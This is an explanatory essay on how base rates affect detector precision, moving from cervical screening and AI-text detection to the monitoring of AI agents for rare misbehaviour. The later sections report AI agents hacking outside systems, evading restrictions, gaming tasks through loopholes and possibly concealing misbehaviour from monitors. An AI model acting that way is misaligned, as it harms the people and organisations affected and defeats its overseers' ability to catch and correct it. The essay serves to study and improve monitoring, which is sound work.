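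*Impact of HPV vaccination on cervical screening performance* (Lei, Ploner and colleagues, 2020) cites a national Scottish study in which the precision of a high-grade cytology result was 16% lower for vaccinated women than for unvaccinated ones. The number of referrals needed to find one case was 38% higher, although sensitivity and specificity were maintained. A 16% fall in precision means only 19% more high-grade results per case, so the 38% presumably includes referrals for milder abnormalities. *Are We Facing a New Colposcopic Practice in the HPV Vaccination Era?* reports that the precision of colposcopy also fell among Scottish women aged 20 and 21, from 79% in 2008/9 to 67% in 2013/14.

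Lei and colleagues studied about 153,000 Swedish women who had their first routine screening at 23. Their counts let us check whether only the base rate changed. If so, vaccinated women should have had fewer true flags but about as many false ones.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated before 17 |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade result: true flags | 14.7 | 5.4 |
| High-grade result: false flags | 6.3 | 4.0 |
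| High-grade result: precision | 70% | 57% |
| Milder result: true flags | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| Milder result: false flags | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Milder result: precision | 19% | 9% |

The milder results are almost exactly what a change in the base rate alone would produce, but the high-grade results aren't. If false flags had stayed at 6.3 per 1,000, precision would have dropped to 46%, but it was 57% (95% interval 51% to 64%). False flags had fallen by over a third, probably because the vaccine also prevents infections that make cells look abnormal without causing serious disease, so the negatives had changed as well as the base rate.

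The good fit for milder results may be partly luck. In 2015, Sweden began giving women with these results an HPV test first, instead of sending them all straight to colposcopy. This change affected the younger women in the study and lowered the measured precision. After adjusting for year of birth, Lei and colleagues estimate that early vaccination reduced precision by 17% for high-grade results and 44% for milder ones.

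American studies found smaller differences. *Test Performance of Cervical Cytology* (Teoh, Nam and colleagues, 2022) reports a precision of 17.4% for vaccinated and 21.3% for unvaccinated people in a group of nearly 47,000. In *Positive predictive value of cervical cancer screening results recommended for colposcopy* (2025), the figures for women aged 25 to 29 were 16.4% and 19.8%. Among the vaccinated women in that age group, precision was 12.1% for those who had their first dose by age 20 and 18.8% for those vaccinated later. We would expect this difference, because earlier vaccination prevents more disease.

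Many countries are replacing cytology with a test for HPV, and vaccination will probably change the accuracy of that test too. The vaccines that today's young women received protect mainly against HPV types 16 and 18, the most dangerous of the 13 or so types that the test detects. With fewer of those infections, fewer women without disease should test positive, which would lower the false-positive rate. But types 16 and 18 can also mask other types in a mixed infection. Once they are gone, the test may pick up more of the other types, which are less likely to cause disease, and this would raise the false-positive rate. The effect on sensitivity is hard to predict. Screening programmes therefore need to track errors separately for vaccinated and unvaccinated women.

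### Error rates that move with the base rate

Earlier calculations treated a detector's error rates as fixed while the base rate changed. Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined this assumption with data from 23 meta-analyses of medical tests. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern, but specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. The Swedish high-grade results also show fewer false flags where disease was rarer.

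Something similar is likely with AI detectors, because where many people let a model write for them, many others probably let it polish their work. A university might allow polishing and use the detector from the earlier example, which flags 0.5% of untouched essays, 40% of polished ones and 90% of AI-written ones.

| | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 2% | 20% |
| Polished | 3% | 30% |
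| Untouched | 95% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1.7% | 15% |
| Precision | 52% | 60% |

If the university applied course A's false-positive rate to course B, it would expect a precision of 93% there. The actual precision is 60%, so the university has to measure the rate again in course B.

### Using a second AI detector

A second AI detector should help confirm the first one's flags, as a second HIV test helps confirm a positive result. Suppose each detector catches 90% of AI texts and flags 0.5% of human ones, and the operator acts only when both flag a text. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81% of AI texts and one human text in 40,000. If 0.1% of texts are AI-written, precision rises from 15% with one detector to 97% with two.

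Now suppose the errors overlap, and the second detector also flags 10% of the human texts that the first wrongly flagged. It clears the other 90%, but one human text in 2,000 is still flagged by both detectors, and precision is only 62%.

In the web study by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram and Binoculars made nearly independent mistakes on human text. But the second detector also has to catch AI text, and the researchers' model estimated Binoculars' initial sensitivity on real web pages at 4.6%. The overlap figures imply that Binoculars flagged about 3% of the old English-language pages, so a confirming flag from it on a real web page wouldn't double the odds that the text was AI-written.

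Detectors from the same company tend to miss the same texts. In one large benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. Open Pangram missed 28% of the AI texts, so about 10% got past both detectors. If their misses had been independent, only 3.6% would have. So when both detectors clear a text, that is much weaker evidence of human authorship than it seems.

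Shared misses do less harm when the operator only wants to confirm flags. Detectors that miss the same texts also tend to catch the same texts, so requiring two flags loses fewer true positives. In the web study's old sample, Pangram 4 cleared every page that Open Pangram had wrongly flagged. An operator could run a cheap detector on everything and pay for a better one only on the flagged items, much as HIV programmes do with their second and third tests. The operator should first check that the better detector also clears false flags on private material, which it is unlikely to have learned from.

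The check is simple but needs a large control corpus. If the first detector flags 50 out of 10,000 human texts and the second flags none of those 50, the true overlap (the share of the first detector's false flags that the second also flags) could still be as high as 6%. Both detectors would then flag up to one human text in 3,300, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% could be as low as 73%. Showing that the overlap is below 1% would take about 300 false flags from the first detector, which requires about 60,000 control texts.

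### No biopsy for text

In cervical screening, a biopsy settles most cases, and researchers can use the results to work out how often cytology was right. AI detection has no such reference test for ordinary text. If two detectors disagree about an essay, a third adds another result, but it is unknown how much its errors overlap with theirs.

The nearest equivalents are a watermark and an AI company's own record of what its models wrote. Either can give strong evidence that a particular model produced a text, but only if the model is one of that company's.

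Unlike HIV testing, AI detection also has to deal with people who are trying to beat it. A student can run an essay through two popular detectors and keep rewriting it until both pass it. For texts like that, the detectors' misses aren't independent, however different their methods are.

### Human reviewers

Many organisations have a person review flagged items. The base rate of AI text in the reviewer's queue is the detector's precision. For the imaginary detector from the beginning, that was 95% at an overall base rate of 10%, but only 15% at 0.1%. As AI text becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of the queue, and experiments suggest that the reviewer's judgment may change too.

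Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, a task a bit like checking luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Levari and colleagues (2018) found what looks like the opposite effect, which they called prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when other volunteers judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

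Both results could be right, because the tasks differ. A tool is either in the picture or not, and people who seldom find one stop looking sooner. "Blue" has no exact boundary, and people count more dots as blue when blue ones become rarer. Judging whether an essay sounds like a model wrote it seems closer to judging the dots, so as AI essays become rarer, reviewers may begin to suspect ordinary human prose. Looking for a made-up reference in a long bibliography is closer to searching for tools, so reviewers may be more likely to miss one when they are rare. Neither experiment involved trained people reviewing text, so this is a guess about where each effect would appear. Lei and colleagues expect rarer disease to affect how laboratory staff read slides, but don't say in which direction.

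Reviewers also tend to know that a detector has flagged the item they are reviewing, and this knowledge can affect their decisions. *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* describes a large English pilot in which some laboratories read slides without an HPV result, while others read only slides from women they knew had tested positive for HPV. The odds of sending a woman with any abnormality straight to colposcopy were 16% higher when staff knew about the positive test.

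The odds of finding serious disease after a direct referral rose by 17%. Precision stayed about the same overall, so the extra referrals were about as likely to be right as the others, even if one might call the added suspicion bias. Among women aged 50 to 64 with high-grade results, precision rose from 71% to 83%. The laboratories had quality controls, and biopsies could show whether the added suspicion was justified. A school panel that becomes more suspicious after seeing a detector's score usually has no way to check whether its suspicion is justified.

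It therefore helps to have reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the score. If they see the score first, their agreement partly reflects the flag itself, and the operator shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

The operator can also slip texts of known origin into the queue. Adding ten human and ten AI texts to every hundred flagged ones gives 200 results for each kind after 2,000 flags, enough to notice if reviewers are getting much stricter or more careless. The hidden texts should look like the flagged ones. Human texts that the detector has wrongly flagged are especially useful, because they are the kind of human text that reviewers will see in the queue.

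### Investigating only the flagged items

Swedish women with normal cytology results didn't routinely have a biopsy, so Lei and colleagues could measure cytology's precision but not how many cases it had missed. An operator who investigates only flagged texts is in the same position.

A few spot checks on unflagged texts can make matters worse if the operator pools the results. Suppose a detector catches 50% of AI texts and flags 0.5% of human ones. It checks 10,000 texts, 10% of them AI-written, and the operator investigates every flagged text and a random 5% of the others.

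| | All texts | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, flagged | 500 | 500 |
| AI-written, not flagged | 500 | 25 |
| Human-written, flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Human-written, not flagged | 8,955 | 448 |

A flag makes a text more likely to be investigated, which biases estimates of a detector's accuracy that use only investigated texts. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Here, the investigated texts suggest a sensitivity of 95% (500 of 525 AI texts flagged) and a false-positive rate of 9% (45 of 493 human texts flagged), but both figures are badly wrong.

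To correct for this, the operator can count each unflagged text it investigated as 20 texts, because it checked one in 20 of them. The 25 missed AI texts then stand for 500, and the estimated sensitivity is 50%. An estimate based on only 25 missed texts is rough, but it is centred on the right answer as long as the investigated texts are a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### One flagged document

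Everything so far concerns large numbers of items, but often a detector flags a single document and someone has to decide what to do about its author. That happened to the winner of the Caine Prize in October 2026, after *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story. The winner denies using AI.

The Caine Prize investigated for a month. On 11 November it confirmed the award and said its review had found no evidence that AI had produced the story (Caine Prize, *Press*). *The Atlantic* defended its article by saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winning stories as fully human, and that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the detector was right (NPR, *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026).

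Turning a flag into a probability requires a base rate, and there are several to choose from. About 24% of web pages contain AI text, but a prize-winning story is not much like a typical web page. Short stories published in 2025 would be a closer match, and stories entered for this prize closer still. Narrower groups fit better, but less is known about them, and nobody seems to have measured the base rate for either of these two.

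The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how often the detector flags AI stories and human stories. It is also uncertain, but one can put limits on it. The 25 earlier winners are a well-matched but tiny control corpus. With no flags among 25, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 11%, so if the detector catches 90% of AI stories, this evidence alone shows only that a flag multiplies the odds by at least 8. The stories are also well known, and the detector may have been trained on some of them. Epoch AI's test of an earlier version of Pangram included 165 human fiction passages with no flags, which gives a ratio of at least about 50. The company's own overall false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would give 9,000.

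Here is what those three ratios would mean for a flagged story about which nothing else is known:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 8 | Likelihood ratio 50 | Likelihood ratio 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 34% | 99% |
| 5% | 30% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 67% | 93% | over 99.9% |

The table doesn't give the probability for the Caine Prize story, because the review collected other evidence about the story. It does show why a single percentage for a flagged document is misleading. A report of a flag would do better to give the likelihood ratio, the number and kind of control texts behind it, and the detector's version, so that readers can apply the base rate they think fits. It should also make clear that a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't mean the author has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent.

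How the story came to be checked also matters. If journalists run 1,000 human-written stories through a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 500, it has an 86% chance of flagging at least one. The public will probably hear only about that one. The relevant base rate is the one for all 1,000 stories, not for the few that cause a scandal.

Unequal checking can also do harm even when the detector's false-positive rate is the same for every group. According to NPR, all the authors caught up in this year's literary disputes were nonwhite, and the chair of the Caine Prize has called the pattern racism. NPR also notes that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. Both could be true, because if people check one group's stories ten times as often as another's, that group will get ten times as many false accusations.

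Other evidence can raise or lower the odds. The Caine Prize review included interviews with the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent investigator examined the metadata of four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and publisher also supplied documents showing how the story developed between April and June 2025.

Evidence such as a writer's drafts has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose 80% of honest writers could produce a convincing set of drafts, as could 20% of people who had secretly used AI. Such drafts would cut the odds of AI use to a quarter. If the base rate is 5% and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 50, they would lower the probability that a flagged story is AI-written from 72% to 40%. If the writer could not produce them, the odds would instead quadruple, and the probability would rise to 91%.

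The 80% and 20% are invented, and real figures would be hard to get. Many honest writers overwrite a single file or work on paper, and someone who copied a model's text out by hand would have a plausible editing history. An interview adds less evidence if the person has prepared by studying the same drafts, so one can't simply multiply the two ratios. Drafts are also better evidence against the claim that a model wrote the whole story than against the claim that it polished the last version.

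For 2027, the Caine Prize will ask publishers for a declaration about AI with every story they submit, and will ask shortlisted writers for one too. A signature won't change the odds that a story was written with AI much, since people who hide their AI use would probably sign as well, but a well-worded declaration does settle in advance what counts as a violation. A prize could also collect drafts from everyone on its shortlist before anybody runs a detector. It would then know what honest writers' drafts usually look like, and would already have evidence to examine if someone were accused.

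## Monitoring AI systems for misbehaviour that is very rare

A literary prize can take a month to investigate one flagged story, but an AI company may have to screen millions of runs by its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer largely unaided). Nearly all of those runs are harmless, so the base rate of misbehaviour is far lower than the base rate of AI writing.

### What a monitor reads

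A monitor can read an agent's actions, its messages to the user, and the reasoning that many models write out before they act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can work far better than reading actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent may copy a file for an innocent or a harmful purpose, and a monitor may be able to learn which from the reasoning.

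The operator must also choose whether the monitor judges each action separately or the run as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose individual steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome its users wouldn't have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole run.

The choice also affects false positives. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless runs that contain 500 actions. The rates below are all per run.

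### Tests in which half the examples are misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. In some examples, the model violates safety rules or permissions. In others, a hint in the prompt sways its reasoning, or it exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task properly.

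Researchers tested 22 language models as monitors and measured each one's miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate). Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, and the open-source models missed more misbehaviour than the others.

A test of this size can't establish a false-positive rate low enough for rare misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that flagged none of the 1,505 harmless examples could still have a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which would mean 20,000 false flags in 10 million runs.

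The harmless examples also differ from ordinary use because they come from requests that the researchers chose or altered to bring out misbehaviour. Most of an agent's work is routine, so the false-positive rate in use might be lower. It could also be higher, because Yang and colleagues kept a loophole example only if two experts agreed that it was misbehaviour and a clearly harmless counterpart existed. Ambiguous runs, which probably cause many false alarms, are therefore under-represented.

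### One run in 100,000

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs and misbehave in 1 of every 100,000. The company's monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the monitor's flags is correct. The same monitor would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the examples were misbehaviour. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 1,700 hours, or 19 hours for each case found.

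Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 cases would still raise 10,000 false flags. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the flags to be right, and to 1 in a million for nine in ten to be right. Showing that a monitor achieves even the first of these rates takes more than 330,000 runs known to be harmless, with no flags among them.

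Computer security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a computer system that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from attacks. Even if a program recognised all 20 and had a false-positive rate of just 1 in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that such programs were limited mainly by how well they avoided false alarms, not by how well they recognised attacks.

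### PreAct-Bench and its 8%

Unlike most tests of monitors, *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also reports what precision would be at a lower base rate. Its synthetic agent runs come in pairs, one ethical and one serving a hidden unethical aim. The monitor reads an unethical run only up to the step before the first openly unethical act, and has to predict whether such an act will follow.

For practical use, *PreAct-Bench* requires a monitor to miss at most 25% of unethical runs and to have a precision of at least 70% when 8% of runs are unethical. None of the seven monitors in its main comparison meets both requirements.

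| Monitor | Unethical runs missed | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 27% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 32% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 45% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 90% |

GPT-5.4 does meet both requirements in one of the five subject areas, academic tasks, where it missed 22% and raised no false flags. The task is also harder than ordinary monitoring, because the monitors had to foresee misbehaviour without seeing the openly unethical steps. When those steps were included, GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 in every area. The failures in the table therefore don't show that monitors overlook misbehaviour once it has happened.

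Restating the results at a base rate of 8% changes which monitors look good. The benchmark's main ranking uses the F1 score on an even mix. On that measure, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scored 0.667 in all five areas, above GPT-4o (0.613) and gpt-oss-120b (0.455). A program that flagged everything would also score 0.667, but at a base rate of 8% its precision would be 8%, compared with 90% for gpt-oss-120b.

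*PreAct-Bench* also reports that letting models reason before answering makes them worse monitors. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowered the average F1 from 0.73 to 0.63 but raised precision at 8% from 45% to 83%, so an operator with few reviewers might well prefer the version that reasons. Reasoning did not improve the larger Qwen3 model's precision, and it made the model miss far more cases.

The 8% figure is itself doubtful. It comes from studies of how often people send malicious requests to chatbots, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave. The two rates can differ because a model may refuse a malicious request or misbehave on an innocent one. For ordinary agent runs, 8% is almost certainly far too high.

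A monitor that catches 75% of cases and just reaches 70% precision at a base rate of 8% has a likelihood ratio of about 27 for a flag. Here is what that ratio gives at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 8% | 70% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.03% |

At the lowest rate, only about one in 3,700 flags would be correct for a monitor that passed the benchmark's test. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision on the benchmark, but its precision could also be very low when misbehaviour is rare. The benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical runs, so a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.3% could still raise no false flags on it. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that false-positive rate would mean a precision of 0.2%.

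### What OpenAI's alert counts can prove

Company records cover far more runs than any benchmark. In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. The monitor had checked tens of millions of runs, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

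If there were 20 million runs, 1,000 moderate alerts would mean a false-positive rate of at most about 50 in a million, even if every alert was wrong. A rate of 0.1% would have produced 20,000 alerts. But a low alert count doesn't show that a monitor is good, because it could also result from missing a lot of misbehaviour.

The same difficulty affects the zero at the highest level. If a monitor with sensitivity s checks n runs, and serious misbehaviour has a base rate of π, the expected number of correct alerts is nπs. When no alerts appear, that number is probably below 3, so with 95% confidence

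π < 3/(ns)

The table applies this to 20 million runs.

| Sensitivity to serious misbehaviour | Highest base rate compatible with no alerts | Expected serious cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million | 3 |
| 90% | 1 in 6 million | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 | 300 |

The last column is 3/s. Monitoring twice as many runs without an alert halves the limit on the base rate but does not change the limit on the number of missed cases, which only better evidence about sensitivity can lower.

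OpenAI offered two pieces of such evidence. Its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and it scored perfectly on a test with planted sabotage. But employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to catch, and OpenAI described the planted test as easier than real use. Neither result is much evidence of how well the monitor catches serious misbehaviour that is hard to see, so the true limit could be in any of the lower rows.

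A monitor also misses any misbehaviour in runs that never reach it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that, up to 21 July 2026, OpenAI's system covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). At 75% coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the runs it reads has an overall sensitivity of 68%.

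The limit also applies only to the models and tasks in those five months. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which surprised OpenAI. The March figures weren't wrong about the earlier period, but they couldn't rule out a later incident like this one.

### Whether monitoring would have revealed a higher risk

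In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models inside an organisation from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was "low" on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

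A likelihood ratio can express that doubt. If the company's checks have a probability d of revealing a high risk when one exists, and never raise a false alarm, a reassuring result multiplies the odds of high risk by 1 − d. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 10% would then lower it to about 1% if d is 90%, but only to about 7% if d is 30%. In the second case, most of the reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as the AI system's limited capabilities, which may not last.

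The review is an expert judgment about an argument and doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring misses. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

### How this differs from detecting AI text

The base rate of misbehaviour can jump with a single model update, whereas the share of AI-written web pages took years to reach a quarter. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but its new model for long tasks often kept looking for a way round it. OpenAI had not seen these failures in its tests before deployment, and paused internal access to the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly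 with scale".

The rate of misbehaviour can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set for Claude Mythos 5. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, the hypothetical monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision above 99%, compared with under 1% when misbehaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs.

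A base rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three, or 1 in 47,000. After a fourth turned up in transcripts that this scan had missed, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. The rate from the cybersecurity tests is more useful for estimating the risk in the next such test, while the rate from the larger search better describes the company's activity as a whole.

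With so few true positives, an operator can't calibrate a monitor the way they would a text detector. The wider search found all four known incidents again, but four out of four shows only that its sensitivity is probably above 47%, and even that assumes the cases are independent. All four came from tests that one outside partner had built, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. They may provide little more evidence than a single case would about sensitivity to other kinds of misbehaviour.

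Planted or synthetic examples can make up for a shortage of real ones, but training a monitor on them may not help it detect real misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small monitor on 153,581 examples, including kinds of misbehaviour that are easy to construct. It improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training data and didn't reliably improve on unfamiliar kinds. A company that tests its monitor only on the kinds of misbehaviour it has planted will overestimate how well the monitor detects others.

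Replaying real incidents is a better test. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its long-task model had misbehaved, and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and the test could include only incidents that somebody had already discovered.

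The incidents that have been discovered are probably the easier ones to detect. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one, OpenAI's monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later. This is good evidence that the monitor can quickly flag misbehaviour that leaves such traces. It can't show how often a monitor would catch a model that concealed what it was doing, and Rein expects concealment to become a bigger problem.

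### Spending the reviewers' time

A company that can't review 10,000 flags could raise the monitor's threshold until the number is manageable, which in practice means setting a review budget and reading the highest-scoring runs. The table shows what reviewers would find among the 10 million runs with different budgets, if the scores of harmless and misbehaving runs follow normal curves of equal width.

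| Runs reviewed | Cases found, reading the highest scores | Cases found, choosing flags at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 1 |
| 500 | 67 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 79 | 18 |
| All 10,090 flags | 90 | 90 |

Ranking helps enormously here, but the normal curves probably overstate the benefit. A few harmless runs may get extreme scores for some odd reason, as web-page templates did with Open Pangram, which would fill the top of the list with false alarms. If the monitor gives most flagged runs the same score, ranking them is no better than choosing at random.

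A jump in the base rate can also go unnoticed under a fixed budget, because the number of reviews stays the same. If a new model misbehaved ten times as often, reading the top 500 runs would find only about 460 of the 1,000 cases. The share of reviewed runs that are misbehaviour would reveal the jump by rising from 13% to 92%, so the budget needs a rule for expanding when that share goes up.

Ranking by severity puts the most harmful possibilities first, even if they are less likely. Suppose one alert has a 2% chance of being a break-in and another has a 60% chance of being a needless file deletion. If a break-in is 1,000 times as bad, the first alert has over 30 times the expected harm. This is usually the right order for reviewers, but it depends on the monitor grading severity correctly. If the monitor grades a serious case as mild, the case goes to the back of the queue, so reviewers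 should also check some alerts with low grades.

Staged checks reduce the number of transcripts that need a full review. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The first stage removed 98% of the transcripts with little risk of missing a break-in, since a model can't break into an outside system without a connection to it. That stage wouldn't help find misbehaviour that needs no connection, and most kinds of misbehaviour have no such simple precondition.

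A second monitor can serve the same purpose if its mistakes differ from the first's. In the example of 10 million runs, a second monitor that kept 90% of the true flags and removed 99% of the false ones would leave 81 true flags and 100 false ones, few enough for people to review.

OpenAI spreads the work of checking alarms across its users. Its new monitor can pause a run and alert the user, who already knows what the agent was supposed to do and can let it continue if the alarm is false. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this would interrupt a user about once in every 1,000 harmless runs. But a user who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss a correct one too.

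All of these methods focus on runs that a program has picked out, so none can reveal what the program misses. A random audit can, but it must be very large when misbehaviour is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an operator would have to audit about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Audits are much better at detecting a large jump. If a new model misbehaved in 1% of its runs, auditing 300 random runs would give the same 95% chance, even if the monitor didn't recognise the new behaviour, as long as the reviewers did.

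## Running a recalibration schedule

A journal runs an AI detector on every submitted abstract. Last quarter, 10% of its 10,000 abstracts were AI-written. The detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it flagged 995 abstracts, and about 95% of those were AI-written. This quarter the detector flagged 1,200 of another 10,000.

| | Last quarter | This quarter, if AI use rose | This quarter, if human writing drifted |
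|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 12.2% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| True flags | 950 | 1,156 | 950 |
| False flags | 45 | 44 | 250 |
| Precision | 95% | 96% | 79% |

Better sensitivity can't explain the increase, because catching all 1,000 AI abstracts would have produced only 1,045 flags. But the editors can't tell from the number of flags whether more authors are using AI or the detector is flagging five times as many honest authors.

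Running the detector on 1,000 recent abstracts known to be human-written could show whether AI use rose or human writing drifted. The detector should flag about 5 of them if AI use rose and about 28 if human writing drifted. A result in between would mean that both had changed. With 15 flags, for example, the false-positive rate would be about 1.5%, the base rate 11.2% and precision 89%.

The journal might get such abstracts by asking authors at conferences to summarise their latest paper under supervision. That is expensive, so it makes sense to start with 300. The editors would expect one or two flags at the old false-positive rate and about eight at the new rate of 2.8%. If they treated five or more flags as a sign of drift, they would catch a rise to 2.8% about 92% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed.

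If the detector flags five or more abstracts, the journal needs the other 700 to set a new threshold. Under the ranking method that Janga and Zhan tested, a target false-positive rate of 0.5% puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score among 1,000 human abstracts. The true rate would then probably be between 0.2% and 1.0%. With only 300 abstracts, the threshold would be the highest score, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.2%.

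Investigating a random sample of 100 of the flagged abstracts would take less work. About 4 should be false flags if AI use rose, and about 21 if human writing drifted. But some authors who used AI will deny it, and if the editors believe them, growing AI use will look like drift.

### Records and reference sets

For every abstract, the journal should record the date, the detector's version, the raw score, the threshold and the verdict. With the raw scores, the journal can apply a new base rate or threshold to past submissions. If its privacy rules permit, it should also keep the text so that it can run a new version of the detector on abstracts from earlier months.

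It also needs four sets of reference texts.

| Reference set | Size | What it helps detect |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts from before 2022 | 3,000 | More false positives after a detector update |
| Recent abstracts written under supervision | 300, then 1,000 if needed | Drift in human writing |
| Abstracts by current AI models | 200 per major model | Lower sensitivity |
| A fixed mixture of human and AI abstracts, with their scores | 100 | Updates that the vendor didn't announce |

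The old abstracts should preferably come from rejected papers that never appeared anywhere, since the vendor may have trained on published ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detector should flag about 15 of the 3,000. If the journal treats 23 or more flags as a warning, it has a 92% chance of noticing if an update doubles the rate, and a 3% chance of a false alarm.

The fixed mixture can be small. If an update changes 3% of verdicts, there is a 95% chance that at least one in a set of 100 will change. Comparing scores is even more sensitive, but the journal should first score the set twice on the same day to check that the detector gives consistent results.

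### Control charts for the share flagged

A control chart is a graph of a measure over time, with limits that show how far it normally varies by chance. Manufacturers developed these charts to monitor production. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose using them to monitor AI in hospitals.

If the usual share of abstracts flagged is p and the journal receives n submissions in each period, the standard limits are

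p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

For this journal, p is 9.95%. The last column below gives the chance that the chart raises an alarm in the first period after the share jumps to 12%.

| Period | Submissions | Usual number of flags | Limits | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 769 | 77 | 52–101 | 15% |
| Month | 3,333 | 332 | 280–383 | 81% |
| Quarter | 10,000 | 995 | 906–1,084 | almost 100% |

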